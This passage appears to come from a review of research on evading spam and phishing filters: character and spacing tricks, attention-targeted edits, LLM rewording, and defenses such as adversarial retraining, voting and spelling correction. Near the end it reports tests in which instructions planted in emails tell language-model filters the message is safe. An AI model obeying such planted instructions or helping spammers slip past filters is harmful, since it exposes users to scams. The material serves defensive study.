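Look-alike letters roughly halved the apps' detection, and added spaces reduced it nearly as much. The researchers' small four-layer BERT handled every visible change well and failed only on look-alike letters. It probably handled invisible characters because BERT's standard tokenizer discards most of them, while it keeps letters from other alphabets.

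The attacks raised one published model's detection rate from 78% on the unaltered messages to between 80% and 89% after each of the six visible changes. Gao and colleagues found a similar effect in email, where a misspelled word tended to make a message look more like spam.

These figures probably understate what a determined spammer could do, because most of the changes were random. Nobody searched for the keyword or letter that would most lower a particular filter's score. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that a service could hinder such a search by temporarily blocking runs of suspiciously similar queries.

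The altered messages also don't look like a random sample of 300. One published model detected 99.7% of them before any change, but only 68.2% of the 5,000 spam messages in the full test set, a difference too large to be due to chance. The percentages for the researchers' own classifiers also fit a sample of 392 better than one of 300. Comparing the same messages before and after a change is still informative, but the absolute detection rates may not apply to spam in general.

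Salman and colleagues write that every system they tested was vulnerable, but they report no attack results for the three online services. Those services performed poorly even on unaltered messages, and the worst caught only 15% of spam. Every app, service and published model missed at least 5% of spam. Promotions made up 55% of a sample of 200 spam messages that most of the published models missed.

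### Retraining on altered messages

To defend their BERT, Salman and colleagues altered 10% of the spam in its training data in all nine ways and retrained it with the altered copies included. They write once that these messages came from the test set, which would inflate the results, but twice that they came from the training set. Detection of spam with look-alike letters rose from 41.3% to 99.5%, and detection of spam with added spaces rose from 94.1% to 98.7%. The false positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%.

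The retrained BERT detected most kinds of altered spam more often than unaltered spam. This may be because the researchers altered only spam, so BERT could learn to treat alterations as a sign of spam. That rule is reasonable for letters from another alphabet inside an English word but risky for typos, which are common in ordinary text messages.

*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) partly avoids this problem by adding random character changes to about a twelfth of the legitimate training messages as well as a quarter of the phishing ones. Like CAD, the detector of planted instructions, it trains on shifted vectors, which get half as much weight as the original messages. The developers test the filter by applying twelve changes that preserve meaning to phishing messages it already catches, and they count it as a failure if any altered version gets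 through.

That filter became usable through changes to its data rather than robustness training. Its first version caught 98.6% of the phishing in its ordinary test but only 0.8% of a separate set of real phishing. The developers then reorganized the training and test data, mainly by limiting how many messages came from each source and by pairing similar phishing and legitimate messages. The later version caught 87.3% of the real phishing.

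#### Kinds of change the classifier hasn't seen

A spammer may also use a change that was not in the training data. Salman and colleagues simulated this by retraining BERT on only two kinds of altered spam, inserted letters and invisible characters. The retrained model detected 96.4% of messages with added spaces and at least 98% with each of the other visible changes, but only 79.7% with look-alike letters. They conclude that training on one change protects well against similar changes but poorly against those that work differently.

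The figures support a milder conclusion. Ordinary BERT already caught 94% to 97% of messages with visible changes, so retraining could improve little there. Training on two kinds of change gave half of full training's improvement on added spaces and two-thirds of its improvement on look-alike letters. The protection therefore transferred to look-alike letters too, but from a much lower starting point.

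In both experiments, the researchers tested the retrained BERT on altered messages they had generated earlier. They didn't run a new search for changes that would fool the retrained model. Adversarial training failed that kind of test when Pruthi and colleagues tried it on misspellings.

### Voting and false alarms

Different classifiers tend to have different weaknesses, so a message that evades one may not evade another. Salman and colleagues therefore combined several classifiers and compared three voting rules: label a message as spam if any classifier flags it, if most do, or if all do.

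Only the first rule, which flags a message if any classifier flags it, worked well under attack. With the researchers' three best classifiers, it caught 83.4% of messages with look-alike letters, compared with 45.4% under majority voting and 18.4% when all three had to agree. If the three had failed independently, at least one would have caught 89%, so their weaknesses overlap somewhat.

Letting any classifier block a message also means that any classifier can cause a false alarm. False alarms matter more when spam is rare. If a filter detects a share d of spam and flags a share f of legitimate messages, and a share s of all messages is spam, then

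share of flagged messages that are spam = d × s / (d × s + f × (1 − s))

The last column of the table shows the result of this formula for traffic with 5% spam. Salman and colleagues give only the figure for the fully retrained BERT, and the others are calculated from their published rates.

| Filter | Detects added spaces | Detects look-alike letters | False positive rate | Flagged messages that are spam |
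|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 94.1% | 41.3% | 0.30% | 95% |
| BERT retrained on all changes | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.82% | 86% |
| Any of the researchers' best three | 96.7% | 83.4% | 2.86% | 65% |
| The same three, with BERT retrained on two changes | 97.2% | 88.6% | 2.94% | 64% |
| Any of the researchers' seven | 96.9% | 85.0% | 11.36% | 32% |
| Any of the seven published models | 94.9% | 83.4% | 13.90% | 27% |

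Using seven of the researchers' classifiers instead of three raised the detection rate for messages with look-alike letters by only 1.6 percentage points, but it quadrupled the false positive rate. With seven, about two-thirds of the flagged messages would be legitimate.

Salman and colleagues recommend a combination that includes a retrained BERT. Their evidence supports this mainly for changes that the defender hasn't anticipated. For the nine known changes, the fully retrained BERT alone caught at least 94.6% of the altered messages, with less than a third of the combination's false alarms.

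The researchers prefer majority or unanimous voting for channels that carry bank alerts and login codes, because blocking a legitimate message there does the most harm. They don't report false positive rates for either rule, and both rules lost most of the protection against look-alike letters.

*Scam Shield* (2025) also combines voting with training on altered messages, but its classifiers are fine-tuned large language models. Its developers assembled a dataset of 20,000 ordinary scams, altered scams and harmless messages.

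### Choosing which words to change

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* shows how much tests with random changes understate the danger. The researchers combined two collections of English and Swahili text messages, 27,037 in total, of which only 356 were malicious. They tested three older kinds of classifier that work with whole words and two multilingual neural language models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa.

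Three kinds of attack altered the messages. The first combined look-alike letters, invisible characters and misspellings. The second added or removed spaces and moved punctuation. The third translated key phrases between English and Swahili, which many people in East Africa mix in ordinary messages. Each attack had low, medium and high settings.

Applied without targeting, these attacks lowered the F1 scores of the two multilingual models by less than 3%, even at the high setting. The researchers then targeted the tokens that the model itself gave the most weight. Models of this kind have several "attention heads", each of which assigns every token a weight. The researchers averaged these weights,

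average attention to a token = (weight from head 1 + … + weight from head H) / H

and altered the three, six or ten tokens with the highest averages. The drop in F1 now reached 35%. The table shows F1 scores at the high setting, with targeting only for the last two classifiers.

| Classifier | Original messages | Characters changed | Spacing changed | Phrases translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
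| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| CNN with BiLSTM | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| mBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The multilingual models did better than the older classifiers even though they faced the stronger attack. Their advantage was clearest against translation, probably because they represent a phrase and its translation by similar numbers. XLM-RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on original messages but lost more accuracy than mBERT under all three attacks.

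Character changes lowered the random forest's F1 by 6% at the low setting, 54% at the medium and 95% at the high, so a test with only light changes would have missed the large losses.

With only about 71 malicious messages in the test set, small differences between classifiers mean little. The researchers checked by hand that a sample of altered messages was readable, but nobody rated whether the messages kept their meaning. Attention is only a rough guide to which words matter, and a search using the classifier's scores might cause more errors.

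In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tested the mildest changes. Their DistilBERT classifier was 98.75% accurate on a public collection of 5,574 text messages. They applied the same sequence of edits to a few spam messages, replacing a few characters, adding spaces and appending a polite closing phrase. No message's label changed from spam to legitimate, and most spam scores hardly moved.

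Hummel and colleagues tried only a few messages and did not search for changes that would fool DistilBERT, so they don't conclude from this that it is robust. The same experiment on pictures of handwritten digits shows why accuracy on unaltered inputs is a poor guide to robustness. An image classifier with almost the same accuracy, 98.63%, fell to 0.41% when an attacker used its gradient to alter the pictures.

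The classifier missed one of their spam messages in its original form, giving it a spam score near 0, but the score rose to nearly 1 after the character replacements. When the researchers cleaned the altered text before classifying it, the score fell back to near 0. Cleaning can therefore remove evidence as well as restore it, which is another reason for a filter to treat unusual alterations as a warning sign.

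### Correcting phishing emails

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* uses spelling correction as its main defense. Its standard cleaning converts an email to lower case, removes digits, symbols and common words, and replaces links with a placeholder. The extended cleaning then corrects words within two edits of a known word and splits words that run together. For example, "gard3n" would become "gardn" in the first stage and "garden" in the second.

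The researchers trained five types of classifier with each kind of cleaning, then used TextAttack to attack 498 phishing emails. They ran DeepWordBug (at most 30 edits), TextBugger (a similarity of at least 0.8) and the attack by Pruthi and colleagues, all with their usual limits. They also ran their own attack, limited to 16 edits. The paper describes the attacker as having full access to the classifier, but these search methods need only its scores.

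The paper reports how many of the successfully altered emails the classifier caught after cleaning. A defender needs to know the share caught out of all 498 emails, which the table gives for a small neural network. This share includes both the emails that cleaning made detectable again and those that the attack failed to disguise. Before the attacks, the network detected 92.4% of the emails with standard cleaning and 87.3% with extended cleaning.

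| Attack | Words changed (extended version) | Standard: under attack | Standard: after cleaning | Extended: under attack | Extended: after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 18% | 28.5% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% |
| Researchers' own attack | 16% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 10.6% | 78.9% |
| TextBugger | 54% | 36.7% | 59.8% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 5% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 77.1% | 82.5% |

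Spelling correction helped a lot against the two attacks with a limit on edits. It did not improve results overall against TextBugger, probably because that attack changed more than half of the words. A minimum similarity of 0.8 evidently allowed much more damage to the text than a limit of 30 edits.

Without the corrector, the network trained on corrected text was easier to fool, perhaps because it had seen few misspellings in training, so it depended heavily on correction. The attacks searched for changes that fooled the classifier alone, and the researchers corrected the text only afterwards. An attacker who could query the whole filter would look for changes that survive correction, so these results are an upper estimate of the protection.

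The researchers write that extended cleaning consistently improved the classifiers, but in the test on emails from later years, it lowered the F1 score of four of the five classifiers that used the same word vectors as the attacks. For the neural network, F1 fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. Judging from the published figures, the network's false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%, while the share of phishing it caught rose from 90.1% to 93.1%.

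All the legitimate emails come from one company between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails date from 2005 to 2024, so a classifier could partly learn to tell the two sources apart without learning to recognize phishing. The random forest's results are also identical for two quite different attacks, which looks like a copying error.

Correcting spelling does not help against a good-word attack, which pads a message with words typical of legitimate mail. When *PhishSigma++* tested this attack, the heaviest padding lowered the F1 score of an older Bayesian filter from 0.97 to 0.02 and that of a published BERT classifier from 0.86 to 0.69. The paper's own detector uses relations between items in the email instead of the wording, and the share of phishing it caught fell by less than one percentage point.

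### Language models as filters

A general-purpose language model can label an email from a short instruction, without training on spam. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 this way on 2,000 emails, half of them phishing. The models were 95%, 94% and 88% accurate, respectively.

The researchers then took 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught and used GPT-4o to reword them in polished business language without changing their meaning. After they discarded refusals and damaged texts, 189 remained. Grok-3 still caught all of them, while GPT-4o missed 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7%.

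In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a very similar rewording got 12% of phishing emails past the conventional detector. The two studies used different emails, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that language models resist rewording as well as a conventional classifier, and sometimes better. The rewriter got no feedback from the filter in either test. Guo and colleagues did use feedback, and their word substitutions often changed GPT-4o's labels for film reviews.

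Hasan and colleagues found five emails with odd characters left over from old mail software, and the models classified these correctly in 42 of 45 attempts. The study didn't test deliberate look-alike letters, and these five emails are too little evidence to say whether a language model handles character changes better than a fine-tuned classifier.

Unlike ordinary classifiers, language models may also obey instructions inside the email they are judging. The researchers added six kinds of planted instruction to the reworded emails, each telling the model that the email was safe. The models missed only 1.1% to 2.9% of these emails. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer with the instruction than without it, presumably because the instruction itself looked suspicious.

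In a separate test of one such instruction on 1,000 original phishing emails, the models missed a larger share, up to 12.3%. That figure overstates the instruction's effect because it includes emails the models would have missed anyway.

False positives seem to be a bigger obstacle to using these models as filters. On a small set of 170 legitimate English emails, GPT-4o flagged 10.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4% and Grok-3 flagged 24.1%. After translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, the averages rose to 13.7%, 24.1% and 43.3%. Rewording the instruction also changed the results considerably. All three models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

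### The results side by side

The table brings together the main results. "None" in the third column means that the attacker made changes without any information from the filter.

| Study and filter | Messages altered | Attacker's knowledge of the filter | Limit on change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, phone apps | 300 spam texts | None | One character per keyword | Detection fell from 79–90% to 47–55% with added spaces |
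| Same study, phone apps | 300 spam texts | None | No stated limit on look-alike letters | Detection fell to 40–43% |
| Same study, BERT | 300 spam texts | None | As for the apps | Detection fell from 99% to 94% with spaces and 41% with look-alikes |
| *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, multilingual models | Small set of malicious texts | Attention weights | Ten tokens | F1 fell from about 0.95 to 0.62–0.64 with changed spacing |
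| Hummel and colleagues, DistilBERT | A few spam texts | None | Fixed, mild changes | No spam text became "legitimate" |
| *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, neural network with spelling correction | 498 phishing emails | Scores, but not the correction step | 30 edits | Detection fell from 87% to 5%, then rose to 78% after correction |
| Same study and filter | 498 phishing emails | Scores, but not the correction step | Similarity of at least 0.8 | Detection fell from 87% to 5%, then rose to 57% after correction |
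| *PhishSigma++*, BERT classifier | Phishing and spam emails | None | Padding up to 80% of the body | F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.69 |
| Hasan and colleagues, language models | 189 phishing emails | None | Reworded with the same meaning | 0–12.7% got through |

The rows differ in both the filter and the strength of the attack, so they can't be used to rank the filters. For neural classifiers, the largest drops came when the attacker could use the filter's scores to search for changes. A filter tested only against fixed or random changes may therefore be much weaker than its results suggest.
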